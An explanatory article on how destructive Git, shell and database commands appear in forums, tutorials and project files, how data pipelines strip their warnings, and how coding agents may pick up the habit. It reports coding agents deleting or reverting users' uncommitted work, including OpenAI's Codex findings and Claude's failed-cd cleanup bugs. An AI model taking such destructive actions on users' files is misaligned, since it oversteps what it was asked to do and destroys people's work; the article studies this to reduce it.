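# Destructive commands in developer forums and documentation as a source of coding agents' habits

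## What the commands destroy and how a coding model is trained

A coding agent is a language model that runs shell commands and edits files in a loop, reading each result before it acts again. Some of the commands it runs are destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data that may not be recoverable. Programmers often use such commands, typing `rm -rf build` to delete a directory of generated files and start afresh when a build goes wrong, or `git reset --hard origin/main` to discard the differences when their copy of a project has drifted from the shared one. A destructive command idiom is a stock use of such a command for a routine purpose. Developers have shared these idioms for many years in forums, tutorials and manuals.

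Language models train on text from developer forums and documentation, and many then practise programming in computing environments that their developers delete after each attempt. Either kind of training might explain why an agent later deletes someone's work on their own computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, has a section on this risk. It gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple requests that can lead an agent to lose data by running `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd`, `git reset --hard` or a forced push.

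How much harm a destructive command does depends on which files, history or data it destroys. These are disposable state if someone can regenerate them or nobody needs them, and valuable state if losing them would mean losing work or money. The text of the command is often identical in both cases.

### What each command removes

Most software projects keep their history in Git, a version control system that stores it as a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the project's files. Atlassian's *Git reset* describes three places where a version of a file can be: the commit history, the working directory (the files on disk) and the staging index, where `git add` puts changes for the next commit. A branch such as `main` is a movable label on a commit, and HEAD marks the commit the developer is working from. `origin/main` is the local record of where `main` was on the shared server at the last contact.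 Files in the index are tracked, and all others are untracked. A project can tell Git to ignore some untracked files, typically build products.

| Command | What it removes | When it is harmless | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard <commit>` | Uncommitted changes to tracked files, newly staged files, and any later commits from the branch | Nothing uncommitted matters, and another branch or the server holds every commit worth keeping | Commits: usually, for about 30 days. Staged contents: sometimes. Other edits: not from Git |
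| `git clean -fdx` | Untracked files and directories below the current one, ignored files included | A build or install step can regenerate all of them | Not from Git, as a rule |
| `git push --force` | Commits on the server's branch that the local branch lacks | Nobody needs those commits | From any copy of the repository that still has them |
| `git push --force-with-lease` | The same commits, but only if the server's branch matches the expected position | The developer has seen and rejected everything the push will replace | The same |
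| `rm -rf <path>` | The path and everything below it | The path is the intended one and its contents are disposable | A backup or disk snapshot, or Git for files in surviving commits |
| `DROP DATABASE <name>` | A whole database, both structure and contents | It holds only test data | A backup |
| `prisma migrate reset` and its equivalents | All the data, after which the tool rebuilds the tables | The same | A backup, or a script that reloads sample data |

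The command `git clean -fdx` deletes untracked files, including those Git has been told to ignore. According to Git's manual page for the command, Git by default deletes nothing without `-f`, `-d` extends the deletion to untracked directories, and `-x` switches off the standard ignore rules. The same page recommends `-x`, possibly together with `git reset`, for getting a pristine directory in which to test a clean build. That is sound advice if the ignored files are all build products, but developers often also have Git ignore `.env` files with passwords and keys, local databases and large datasets, because these do not belong in the shared history. Git therefore has no copy from which to restore them. Running the command with `-n` first lists the files it would delete without deleting any, and using `-X` in place of `-x` removes only ignored files, which spares new source code.

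A forced push acts on the shared server. Git normally rejects a push unless the server's current commit is an ancestor of the new one, so the shared history only grows. The `--force` option removes that check, and the `git push` manual page warns that the remote repository can lose commits. The option applies to every branch in the push, which under some configurations includes branches the developer did not have in mind.

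Suppose Ana rewrites two commits she has already published while Ben pushes a fix to the same branch. Pushing with `--force` removes Ben's fix from the branch. With `--force-with-lease`, Git compares the server's branch with Ana's local record of it, finds Ben's new commit and rejects the push. However, some editors automatically contact the server in the background and update that local record. Ana's record then includes Ben's commit even though she has never looked at it, so the comparison succeeds and the push removes his fix. For this case, Git's manual describes another option, `--force-if-includes`, which checks that Ana's local branch has at some point incorporated the latest commit in her record. Ben can also push his work again if he still has it, which is why an Atlassian article on the subject calls the damage not always completely fatal.

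`rm -rf` works independently of version control and doesn't move files to a recycle bin. The `-r` flag makes it delete directories and everything inside them, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts and errors about missing files. Git can restore committed files unless the deleted directory was the top of the project, which also contains the hidden `.git` directory with the local history and every local recovery record. Much of the danger comes from how the shell works out the path. `rm -rf build` targets a different directory if it is run one level above the project, and if the variable in `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` is empty, the path becomes `/*` and the command deletes everything under the root directory that the user has permission to delete.

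The target is usually even less visible in database commands. `DROP DATABASE` names what it deletes, but PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, does not allow the command inside a transaction, so it cannot be rolled back. A live replica is no substitute for a backup because it copies the deletion too. Web frameworks wrap the same operation in friendlier commands. Prisma, a database toolkit for JavaScript and TypeScript, has `prisma migrate reset`, which drops the database (or empties it if it lacks permission to drop it) and then replays the project's migrations, the files that define the tables. Rails has `db:reset` and Laravel has `migrate:fresh`. All of these commands restore the database's structure but not the records that users had put in it, which is what a developer wants on a test database. A connection setting, often in one of those ignored `.env` files, determines which database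 they reset, so the same command wipes production data if the setting points to the production server.

### A hard reset, worked through

`git reset --hard` affects committed, uncommitted and untracked work differently. Suppose a repository's `main` matched `origin/main` this morning. Since then, its owner has made one unpushed commit, which adds `parser.py`. She has also edited the tracked file `config.py` without staging or committing the change, and created an untracked file, `notes.txt`. She or her coding agent then runs `git reset --hard origin/main`.

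Git first saves the branch's old position as ORIG_HEAD. It moves `main` back to the commit at `origin/main`, then rewrites the index and the files on disk. In *doc*, a set of proposed revisions to the Git manual, Evans (2025) suggested thinking of the rewriting as listing every file in the target commit or the index and making each one match the target. The current wording of Git's manual page for reset fits that account.

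| | Before | After | Can Git restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpushed commit with `parser.py` | At the tip of `main` | Off the branch, and `parser.py` is gone from disk | Yes, through the reflog |
| Uncommitted edit to `config.py` | On disk | This morning's version is on disk | No |
| Untracked `notes.txt` | On disk | Still on disk, if `origin/main` has no file in its way | Not needed here |

The commit survives because of the reflog, the local record of when the tips of branches and other references moved, as Git's manual page for it explains. In this repository it would look roughly like this:

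```
$ git reflog
4f1c2ab HEAD@{0}: reset: moving to origin/main
9d3e7f0 HEAD@{1}: commit: Add parser
$ git branch rescue 9d3e7f0
```

The last line puts a new label, `rescue`, on the abandoned commit, so `parser.py` is safe again. The reflog has no entry that would recover the edit in `config.py`. GitHub's *How to undo (almost) anything with Git* explains that the reflog helps only with committed work and is local to one machine, so a developer cannot use it to restore a colleague's unpushed commits. Wizard Zines' *the reflog* adds that deleting a branch also deletes its reflog. An editor that keeps its own local history might still have the old `config.py`, independently of Git.

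Staged but uncommitted changes are a middle case, because Git may still hold their contents after a hard reset. In an example from Atlassian's tutorial, a developer stages a new file, edits an existing one without staging the edit, and runs a hard reset. Both changes disappear, and the tutorial describes the loss as impossible to undo. That is true of the unstaged edit but too strong for the new file, because `git add` had already stored the file's contents in Git's database, where `git fsck` can find them. The recovered contents may be of little use, though. Gingold (2016) reported to the Git mailing list that he had run `git add .` in a new repository full of code and data, changed his mind about the data, and run `git reset --hard`. He recovered the contents of the files but not their names or directories, and the directory names had recorded the experimental conditions. If he had never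 staged the files, the reset would normally have left them alone.

Published guides differ on how long lost work stays recoverable. Atlassian says Git collects garbage every 30 days, while Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* describes the objects removed as "a few months old". Git's manual page for garbage collection gives more exact defaults. Reflog entries last 90 days, or 30 if their commit is no longer reachable from the current tip of the branch, and the shorter limit applies to the commit with `parser.py`. Garbage collection keeps an object that nothing refers to only until it is two weeks old, which is the limit that matters for staged contents. Automatic collection runs when enough loose objects accumulate (around 6,700 by default) rather than on a schedule, so a repository with little activity may keep unreferenced objects for much longer.

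The hard reset also spares `notes.txt` only if the target commit has no file of that name. An answer on the programming forum Stack Overflow, under the question *why does git reset hard head x leave untracked files behind*, correctly says that Git leaves alone any file that neither the current nor the target commit tracks, but then wrongly generalises that Git never touches untracked files. If a colleague has pushed his own `notes.txt` and a fetch has brought it into `origin/main`, the hard reset writes his file over hers, and since she never staged hers, Git has no copy. The current manual says that `--hard` "may overwrite untracked files". The older text that Evans proposed to replace said more bluntly that untracked files or directories in the way of tracked ones were "simply deleted". That wording made it easier to see that an untracked directory called `data` can be deleted with everything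 inside it if the target commit contains a file of the same name.

A safer command for the same job is `git reset --keep`, which *Git* (adamj.eu, 2024) recommends instead of `--hard`. In the example, `--keep` would move `main` back and remove `parser.py` from disk but leave the edit in `config.py` alone. If the unpushed commit had also changed `config.py`, Git would have stopped without doing anything. The option seems little known. One user whose feedback Evans collected had "never used git reset in any mode other than --hard".

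A hard reset can also be safe. GitHub's guide has a recipe for someone who has made commits on the wrong branch. The developer labels the commits with `git branch feature`, runs `git reset --hard origin/master`, and switches to `feature`, which still has the commits. The label protects only committed work, so a developer who follows the recipe with an uncommitted edit in a tracked file loses the edit.

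### How a coding model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. It does this by reducing the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. If many pages follow a complaint about a broken JavaScript build with `rm -rf node_modules`, a command that deletes a directory of downloaded packages, the model learns to give that command a higher probability after such a complaint. The sum doesn't measure what the command did on the reader's machine, though it does include any warning on the page, because the warning is also text.

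This stage produces the base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions and only continues documents. Given the record of a terminal session, it adds a likely next command.

Supervised fine-tuning uses much the same calculation on a smaller, more selective set of examples, each pairing an instruction with a response worth imitating. For a coding agent, an example can be a whole working session, including the commands and their output. People write some of these sessions. Earlier models generate others, and developers keep the ones that solved the task. A session that ran a needless `git reset --hard` and then fixed the bug passes that filter, so the next model can learn the habit from it.

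In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes the behaviour that scores well more likely. If the task is to repair a bug, the score often comes from running the project's tests at the end. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final result. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs its commands. An agent also has a harness in everyday use, which may differ from the one used in training.

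Each rollout takes place in a training container, an isolated environment that the developers' software creates for one attempt and then deletes. The container starts from a stored image of a project with its dependencies and tests in place, so a thousand attempts at one task can start from identical copies. If the model deletes the project directory, that attempt fails, but this doesn't affect the others. The container normally holds no customer records or colleague's unpushed commits. Nearly everything in it is disposable state, except the files that the task and its tests need.

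Agents in everyday use often work in containers too, but the projects they work on are not disposable. OpenAI says its Codex agents run in an isolated container in the cloud, and that on a user's own machine a sandbox restricts file edits to the current project by default. Both arrangements limit the damage an agent can do outside the project, but they still allow it to run `rm -rf` on a directory of uncommitted work inside the project.

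### Four possible histories of a habit

A fully trained agent asked to fix a failing test in a repository with uncommitted changes might run `git reset --hard` in 30 out of 100 attempts. (All the rates here are invented.) At least four different training histories could produce that rate.

The model may have learned the habit in pretraining, and later training may have changed it little. In that case, the base model would also run the command about 30 times in 100 if placed in the same session. The forum posts and manuals would then be the place to look for the cause, and RL would have contributed only by failing to correct the habit.

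The habit may instead be inherited from the training text and then amplified by RL. For example, the base model might run the command in 5 attempts out of 100. If the attempts that use it to start from a clean directory pass the tests a little more often, or just finish sooner, RL could raise the rate to 30 in 100.

RL may also have created the habit. It can only reward commands that the model tries, but a command tried in 1 of every 10,000 rollouts can still be rewarded 100 times in a million. The difference between amplifying a habit and creating one is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who wants to separate the two has to decide in advance what base rate counts as a habit. The answer also depends on how specifically the habit is defined. A base model may know `git reset --hard` as a way to abandon a failed merge, yet almost never use it when it finds a file it does not recognise.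 If RL teaches it to do that, RL has created a new habit from a command the model already knew.

Finally, the harness or the user may have prompted the command. The harness's instructions might call for a clean working tree before every task, or the user might have typed "reset the branch" and meant something milder. Without that instruction, the rate at which the model runs the command falls from 30 in 100 to 1 or 2 in 100. The model still learned to connect the words with the command during training, but it would rarely have run the command unprompted.

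Real cases can combine these histories, and supervised fine-tuning complicates all of them. A habit that is absent from the base model but present in the finished agent may have come from the fine-tuning demonstrations. A comparison that leaves out the model between fine-tuning and RL can therefore wrongly attribute the habit to RL.

OpenAI's account of its Codex models illustrates how hard it is to tell from outside whether a destructive habit came from developers' writing or from RL. OpenAI observed that the models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they encountered user edits during a rollout. They could have learned this from developers, who often advise one another to discard changes they did not expect, but it could equally have come from RL in containers where no one else ever touched the files. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting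 edits during RL, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also added instructions to the Codex command-line tool telling the agent to clarify such conflicts with the user before continuing. RL can evidently target a habit of this kind wherever it began. But because OpenAI changed both the training and the tool, a fall in destructive actions among the tool's users would not by itself show which change had caused it.

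## How forums, tutorials and project files present the commands

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, holds about 24 million questions, and some of the most popular are about undoing or discarding work in Git. An archived page from the site, *All Questions*, ranks the site's questions by votes as of 27 April 2024. Of the top 50, 16 are about Git, and nine of those invite an answer with a command that deletes or overwrites something.

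| Question | Votes | Views | What the asker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I delete a Git branch locally and remotely? | 20,386 | 11.5 million | To delete or overwrite something |
| How do I force "git pull" to overwrite local files? | 9,647 | 8.5 million | The same |
| How do I remove local (untracked) files from the current Git working tree? | 8,129 | 3.2 million | The same |
| How do I discard unstaged changes in Git? | 6,284 | 4.1 million | The same |
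| Reset local repository branch to be just like remote repository HEAD | 5,727 | 6.3 million | The same |
| How do I undo the most recent local commits in Git? | 26,355 | 14.1 million | To go back, or to move work elsewhere |
| How do I revert a Git repository to a previous commit? | 7,611 | 11.0 million | The same |
| Move the most recent commit(s) to a new branch with Git | 6,553 | 1.8 million | The same |
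| How can I reset or revert a file to a specific revision? | 5,736 | 3.0 million | The same |

Someone who wants to go back or to move work may not need to destroy anything. The person who asked how to undo recent commits had committed the wrong files and had not yet pushed them. *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), a paper on detecting answers written by ChatGPT, uses this question as its example. The human answer it discusses repairs the faulty commit with `git rm`, `git add` and `git commit --amend`, without any reset. (ChatGPT's answer recommended `git delete commit`, a command that does not exist.)

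The answers to the other seven Git questions in the top 50 normally leave people's work intact. These questions cover the difference between `git pull` and `git fetch`, renaming a branch, unstaging a file, checking out a remote branch, making Git stop tracking a file it should ignore, rewording an unpushed commit message and changing a remote's address. Together they had about 33 million views, compared with about 63 million for the nine in the table.

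These figures measure how often people opened a page, not how many ran a command from it, and someone who looks up the same command every month adds a view each time. Looking up commands on forums is also in decline, since *SOGPTSpotter* reports a dramatic fall in Stack Overflow's traffic as developers turn to ChatGPT and similar tools. For a language model, the number of views matters only indirectly, because a thread with eight million views is still one page, though a popular thread is more likely to have copies elsewhere.

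### The force-pull thread

In the question about forcing `git pull`, the asker's repository contains an untracked file, `example.txt`, with the same name as a file on the server. Git stops the pull with an error because the pull would overwrite the untracked file. The asker wants to pull anyway.

In a November 2023 copy of the thread, the top answer had 12,958 votes, more than the question had five months later. The answer opens with a warning and shows how to save local commits to a backup branch. Other answers give only commands. Commenters report losing work and disagree about whether untracked files survive.

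Both sides can be right, because the outcome depends on whether the target commit contains a file at the same path as the untracked one, as it does for the asker's `example.txt`. Milder methods leave that file alone but don't solve the asker's problem. Running `git reset --hard HEAD` and then `git pull` discards edits to tracked files, but Git still refuses the pull because `example.txt` is there. A plain `git stash`, which sets uncommitted changes aside for later, also leaves untracked files in place unless the user adds `-u`. Someone who tries the usual suggestions from mild to severe may therefore find that the first one that works destroys the file. Renaming `example.txt` before pulling would also work, and nothing would be lost.

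These differences are hard to see from the thread. In *Git Sync*, a discussion on a chat forum for the healthcare data standard FHIR, Grieve (2020) asked for a command to put in a batch file that would get rid of any issue and leave the local copy fully synchronised. He linked to the force-pull thread and said he couldn't tell whether its many options were all equivalent. A colleague replied that he manually brings up the list of changed files, selects them, and deletes or reverts them. This gives him a chance to notice a file he wants to keep, whereas a batch file with a hard reset would run without that check even when the repository contains something valuable.

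Many readers of a thread like this never see the comments about lost work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Does the hiding mechanism for Stack Overflow comments work well?*, analysed 22.7 million answers and their 32.2 million comments, using data from September 2017. By default, Stack Overflow showed at most five comments under an answer, ranked by votes and then by age, and readers had to click a link to see the rest. This hid 4.4 million comments. Only about 6% of answers had hidden comments, but those answers were on pages that drew around 30% of all views. The researchers also read samples of hidden and visible comments. More than half were informative, for example because they pointed out a flaw in the answer or suggested an alternative, and the hidden comments were as informative as the visible ones.

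If a question had more than 30 answers, the site by default showed only comments with at least one vote, and 87% of all comments had none. The force-pull question has 53 answers, and seven of the nine questions in the table have more than 30. Under this rule, a new comment saying that a command had deleted someone's files would stay hidden until another user voted for it. Zhang and colleagues did not single out destructive commands, so we can't tell from their study how many warnings readers missed this way. A model's training data may also contain no comments at all, depending on how its developers process the site.

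The warning at the top of the leading answer may be newer than the commands below it, though the 2023 copy doesn't date it. If so, anyone who copied the answer before someone added the warning would have copied only the commands. Edits like this are common enough to affect research. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated six earlier security studies of code from the site on newer data, and four gave significantly different results. One example in the paper is code posted in January 2013 with three security weaknesses. Nobody had edited it by December 2018, but by July 2020 someone had fixed two of the three weaknesses. Comments are known to prompt such edits, so a complaint about lost work can lead to a warning in the answer. Jallow and Bugiel also describe SOTorrent, a dataset that tracks the versions of each block of text and code in a post. A researcher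 could use it to date changes to the force-pull answer within the period it covers.

### How the advice travels

freeCodeCamp's *When do you need to overwrite local files?*, a tutorial from an organisation that teaches programming, credits the force-pull thread as its source. It begins by addressing readers who "feel the need to discard all your local changes", and warns that they will lose those changes and any commits they haven't pushed. The procedure follows:

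```
git fetch --all
git reset --hard <remote>/<branch_name>
```

The backup branch appears further down, under "Additional Information", along with a reminder that it does not protect uncommitted changes, even staged ones. A careful reader has everything needed to avoid losing work, but someone who copies only the first block of commands gets no backup.

The tutorial's warning is also wrong that untracked files "will not be affected". It repeats one side of the commenters' dispute as fact, and the claim is false for the `example.txt` that prompted the original question. The warning overstates the risk to unpushed commits, which can normally be recovered through the reflog for weeks. A reader who trusts it could therefore worry about the commits and leave the untracked file unprotected.

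Safer advice spreads in the same way. Sentry's *Force Git Pull to Overwrite Local Files*, a help page from an error-monitoring software company, addresses almost the same question and recommends `git stash` as the simplest and safest solution. The user sets the changes aside, pulls, and can then put them back. Happy Git with R's *Pull, but you have local work*, part of a guide to Git for users of the statistical language R, bases its instructions for stashing on a Stack Overflow answer. The guide's author isn't fond of the method because the user still has to resolve the conflict by hand if the two sets of changes overlap. Another freeCodeCamp article shows how to overwrite local changes, but first explains that Git doesn't do this by default for safety reasons.

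The most popular answer in the thread includes a warning and a backup, and developers who want to keep their work can find good instructions, so it would be wrong to call the genre reckless. A handful of pages can't show how common such advice is across the web. Estimating that would require a random sample of answers and a record of whether each has a warning, what the warning covers and whether it is correct.

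### Who asks, and what they have already decided

Forum questions would be an unrepresentative sample of the times Git refuses to overwrite something even if every answer were correct and carried a warning. People who ask how to discard their work have usually decided to discard it, while those who want to keep it tend to commit or stash it without posting a question.

Suppose Git refuses a pull for 1,000 developers. (The numbers are made up.) Of these, 100 don't care about their local changes and 900 do. Half of the 100 look for help online, but only one in 20 of the 900 do so, because committing their work is routine for them. That makes 50 people who want to discard their changes and 45 who want to keep them. In symbols:

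P(discard | refusal) = 100/1,000 = 10%

P(discard | refusal and asks for help) = 50/95 ≈ 53%

A thread's title narrows who posts in it. A page called "How do I force git pull to overwrite local files?" mostly attracts people who want to overwrite something, so someone who answers with a hard reset is probably right about what the person asking wants. An agent has less reason to assume this when git pull refuses to overwrite local changes while it is fixing a bug. Its user could be anyone who runs into that refusal, and may not know that the local changes exist.

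A model that reads the whole page can still correctly learn that a hard reset suits people who want to discard their changes, because the title includes the asker's wish to overwrite local files. But the wish and the error message occur together on such pages, so either one predicts the command. A model that had seen only these pages would have little basis for telling whether the wish or the error justifies the command. Pages where someone gets a similar error but keeps their work, such as the instructions from Sentry and Happy Git with R, would help separate the two. How strongly the selection effect shapes a model therefore depends partly on the balance between the two kinds of page in its training data, which nobody can work out from vote counts.

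Readers are a more varied group than askers. Some of the 8.5 million views must have come from people who pasted Git's error into a search engine before deciding what to do. These readers got both the decision and the command from the page, and their main protection was the warning at the top of the leading answer.

### Deletion in project files

A great deal of deletion advice never takes the form of advice. Software projects contain files of instructions for building, testing and installing the software, and many of these delete something as a matter of routine. A Makefile, which lists named tasks for the build tool Make, often has a `clean` task such as this one:

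```
clean:
	rm -rf build dist
```

A README, a project's introductory document, may tell users to run `rm -rf node_modules && npm install` if installation fails. Dockerfiles, which describe how to build a container image, often include `rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/*` to remove downloaded package lists and shrink the image. A test script may create a temporary directory and delete it on exit, or drop a test database and rebuild it before each run.

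Project files rarely include warnings about deletion commands, and in most cases they don't need them. The author knows that `build` is disposable because another part of the same project generates it, but someone who reads only the `clean` task has to infer this from the directory's name. The selection effect also takes a different form here. People write `clean` tasks for directories they can regenerate, so a recursive deletion in these files nearly always has a disposable target.

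In *Bash in the Wild*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how common deletion is in scripts for Bash, a widely used command shell. They collected 1,352,768 distinct scripts from 516,659 public repositories on GitHub, and a second set of 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 shell projects with the most stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. They then calculated the share of scripts that used each of 156 standard commands at least once, so a script with 50 deletions counted the same as a script with one.

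| | All scripts | Scripts from popular projects |
|---|---|---|
| Use `rm` | 33.1% | 17.7% |
| Use `mkdir`, which creates a directory | 30.1% | 18.6% |
| Use `cp`, which copies files | 23.0% | 9.4% |
| Use `mktemp`, which creates a temporary file or directory | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Change directory without checking that it worked | 21.5% | 8.1% |

In the large collection, `rm` was the most common of the GNU core utilities, the basic file and text programs on most Linux systems. It was less common in popular projects, but so were `mkdir` and `cp`, so the difference isn't evidence that their developers avoid deletion in particular. Even if every script that called `mktemp`, which creates temporary files and directories, also used `rm`, those scripts would be only about a tenth of the ones in the large collection that delete something. The rest must get their targets in some other way, for instance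 from a fixed name or a variable.

The study counted any use of `rm`, including the removal of a single file, so at most a third of the scripts use `rm -rf`. It did not record whether the targets were disposable. The 156 commands did not include `git`, and the sample did not include Makefiles, Dockerfiles or READMEs. GitHub's search also limited the large collection to 1,000 scripts for each narrow range of file sizes, so its proportions may differ from those of GitHub as a whole.

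The last row of the table comes from ShellCheck, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in shell scripts. An unchecked change of directory was its most common complaint about the large collection. The pattern is harmless in many scripts but dangerous in one like this:

```
cd "$BUILD_DIR"
rm -rf *
```

If the directory does not exist, `cd` fails, the script continues in the directory it started from, and `rm` deletes most of what is there. Writing `cd "$BUILD_DIR" || exit` would stop the script before the deletion. Dong and colleagues do not report how many of the unchecked directory changes were followed by a deletion, but they did find related mistakes in a sample of 200 commits intended to fix bugs. Of the 57 bugs that came from misuse of Bash's features or commands, eight concerned files, paths or directories, mostly because the script's author had assumed that something existed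 without checking.

### Finding dangerous deletions before they run

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a tool that searches for such mistakes without running the script. SaSh represents each unknown value, such as a user-supplied path, with a symbol that can stand for many values. It follows the branches the script could take and models which files each command would create, move or delete. A constraint solver then checks whether any branch can end in a harmful result, such as deleting a home directory.

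Their main example is a script that updated Steam, a games platform, on Linux. In 2015 a user reported that it had deleted everything on the system that belonged to him. Two lines were responsible, with 342 others between them:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the directory that contains the script. `$0` holds the path that launched it, and `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which turns `/opt/steam/update.sh` into `/opt/steam`. The script moves to that directory, and `echo` prints its name, which is stored in `STEAMROOT`. If someone launches the script from its own directory as plain `update.sh`, there is no slash to remove. The script then tries to move into `update.sh`, which is a file, so `cd` fails, `echo` never runs and `STEAMROOT` is empty. The second line becomes `rm -rf /*`. SaSh found the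 fault in 4.8 seconds by following the branch on which `cd` fails. Checking that `STEAMROOT` is not empty before the deletion fixes it.

The researchers tested SaSh on 61 real programs with 116 documented bugs, which they gathered from Stack Overflow and other forums, GitHub, bug trackers and several well-known accidents. Not all the bugs involved deletion. SaSh found 115 of the bugs and raised no false alarms about them in the corrected versions. ShellCheck gave some relevant warning for 42. The comparison probably favours SaSh, because the researchers drew up its list of harmful behaviours after reviewing these same programs. But they also ran it on open-source projects and found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 projects. They confirmed each bug by hand, and maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing.

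Going by the descriptions in the paper's appendix, 22 of the 70 are deletions that can reach further than intended because of how the script handles a path, usually because it leaves out the quotation marks. If `$DIR` is `/home/ana/my project`, the shell splits `rm -rf $DIR/build` at the space and deletes `/home/ana/my` and `project/build`. Twelve of the 22 were in the build scripts of a compiler for P4, a language for programming network equipment. These are ordinary cleanup commands in working projects, and they presumably caused no trouble because the developers' own paths had no spaces.

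Forums contain accounts of accidents as well as recipes. The 61 programs include a MongoDB backup script whose author lost a database by running it, as he explained on Stack Overflow in 2019. He had marked his comments with `//`, as in C, instead of the shell's `#`. Bash treats `NAME=value // note` as an instruction to run a command called `//` with `NAME` set only for that command, so the variables were not set for the rest of the script. Other programs in the set come from people who deleted a home folder or ran a system-wide `find` command with `rm` attached. Posts like these link the command to the loss it caused, which gives a model trained on them some evidence of what can go wrong.

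Six of the programs come from reports about Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One is a one-line build cleanup in which `rm -rf *` follows a failed `cd`. Claude could have learned this from human scripts, many of which don't check whether `cd` succeeded, but the mistake is also easy to make independently, so the resemblance alone isn't enough to tell where it came from.

The one bug that SaSh missed was in debootstrap, a program that installs the Linux distribution Debian into a directory. With the option `--print-debs`, it prints a list of the packages it would need and then deletes the directory the user named. Someone who only wanted the list would not expect that. Lazarek and colleagues say SaSh missed the bug because it depends on what the developer intended. SaSh could catch it by treating every path a user supplies as critical, but would then also warn about all scripts that delete such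 paths on purpose.

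## Which parts of the advice reach the training corpus

Before developers train a language model on forum posts, their software usually extracts the posts from raw data, strips the formatting, chooses and orders the answers, and removes documents that look like duplicates or junk. A destructive command can lose its warning at any of these steps.

The leading companies don't publish their corpora, so outsiders can't check what happened to a given page. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classes GPT, Claude and Gemini as models that outsiders can only query. The developers of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek release their models but withhold most details of the training data. Stack Overflow sells access to more than 58 million questions and answers "with feedback signals from users and moderators", and advertises a partnership with OpenAI, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI trains on the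 comments. Open corpora therefore have to serve as proxies. They show how some documented pipelines process a forum page, but a company's own pipeline may process it differently.

### From the data dump to plain text

Corpus builders usually get forum posts from a data dump of Stack Exchange, the network of sites that includes Stack Overflow. *YuLan* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a report on a 12-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China, lists what each site's archive contains, including posts, comments, votes and edit histories. The archive stores comments separately from posts, so software that reads only the posts gets every question and answer but no comments. Corpus builders can therefore lose the comments without deciding to remove them. If they read the comments, they also get those that Stack Overflow hid from most visitors.

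Official Stack Exchange data dumps stopped appearing on the Internet Archive after July 2024. Volunteers have continued the series, and Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) runs to the end of 2025.

Next, the software removes the markup. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from its published description, which included stripping HTML tags from Stack Exchange posts. A bold warning loses only its emphasis, but the loss of strikethrough is more serious. Someone who learns that `git clean -fdx` deleted a reader's passwords might cross out the command and write a safer one underneath. Without the tags, both commands look like current advice.

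### Which answers and comments survive

The documented pipelines differ most in how they select answers and whether they keep comments. The LLaMA recipe sorts answers by score. Zhu and colleagues also discard low-scoring answers. *Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the code model StarCoder 2 and its training data, which exclude any question with fewer than three answers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed text that puts each question, its answers and the comments on both into a single document. Qin and colleagues use an existing dataset whose builders reconstructed whole threads from posts and comments.

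| Pipeline | Answers kept | Order of answers | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues, following LLaMA | Those on the 28 largest sites | By score | Not mentioned |
| Zhu and colleagues | Up to five per question, each scoring 4 or more | Accepted answer first, then by score | Present in the dump, but the description covers extracting only questions and answers |
| Lozhkov and colleagues | Those to questions with at least three answers that pass a relevance filter | Not stated | Not mentioned |
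| Kandpal and colleagues | All | Accepted answer first, then by votes | Kept |
| Qin and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Kept |

The first three pipelines probably dropped comments, since their descriptions cover only questions and answers, though they don't say that comments were removed. According to Weber and colleagues, Dolma, another large open corpus, includes RedPajama's Stack Exchange data. Any comments missing from that data are therefore also missing from Dolma's copy.

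Forum pages can also enter a corpus through general web crawls. Of the roughly 1.2 trillion tokens in RedPajama's first version, 878 billion came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and only 20 billion from Stack Exchange. A crawled copy of a thread, from the original site or one that republished it, may include the visible comments unless the text-extraction software discards them. A model may therefore have been trained on comments even if the Stack Exchange portion of its corpus contains none.

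### One thread in two pipelines

Suppose someone asks how to make a local branch match the server. The accepted answer has a score of 9 and gives a hard reset, with a warning about uncommitted changes. A commenter adds that the reset also deleted an untracked folder. A second answer, with a score of 2, recommends stashing first. (The thread is invented, and the layout below is schematic.)

The pipeline that Kandpal and colleagues describe keeps all of it:

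```
How do I make my branch match the server?
My main has drifted from origin/main. I want the server's version.

git fetch
git reset --hard origin/main
Warning: this discards uncommitted changes to tracked files.

It also deleted my untracked "data" folder, because the server
has a file with that name.

Run git stash -u first, in case you want something back.
```

The one that Zhu and colleagues describe produces a shorter document:

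```
How do I make my branch match the server?
My main has drifted from origin/main. I want the server's version.

git fetch
git reset --hard origin/main
Warning: this discards uncommitted changes to tracked files.
```

The warning inside the answer appears in both versions because it is part of the post. Without the comment, though, the warning looks complete, and nothing in the shorter document indicates that untracked files are at risk. The vote threshold has also removed the safer method. (Zhu and colleagues describe scores from 0 to 10, but votes on the site can reach the thousands, so their threshold may apply to a rescaled score.) Weber and colleagues' recipe would keep the stash answer but probably not the comment. Lozhkov and colleagues would drop the whole thread because it has only two answers.

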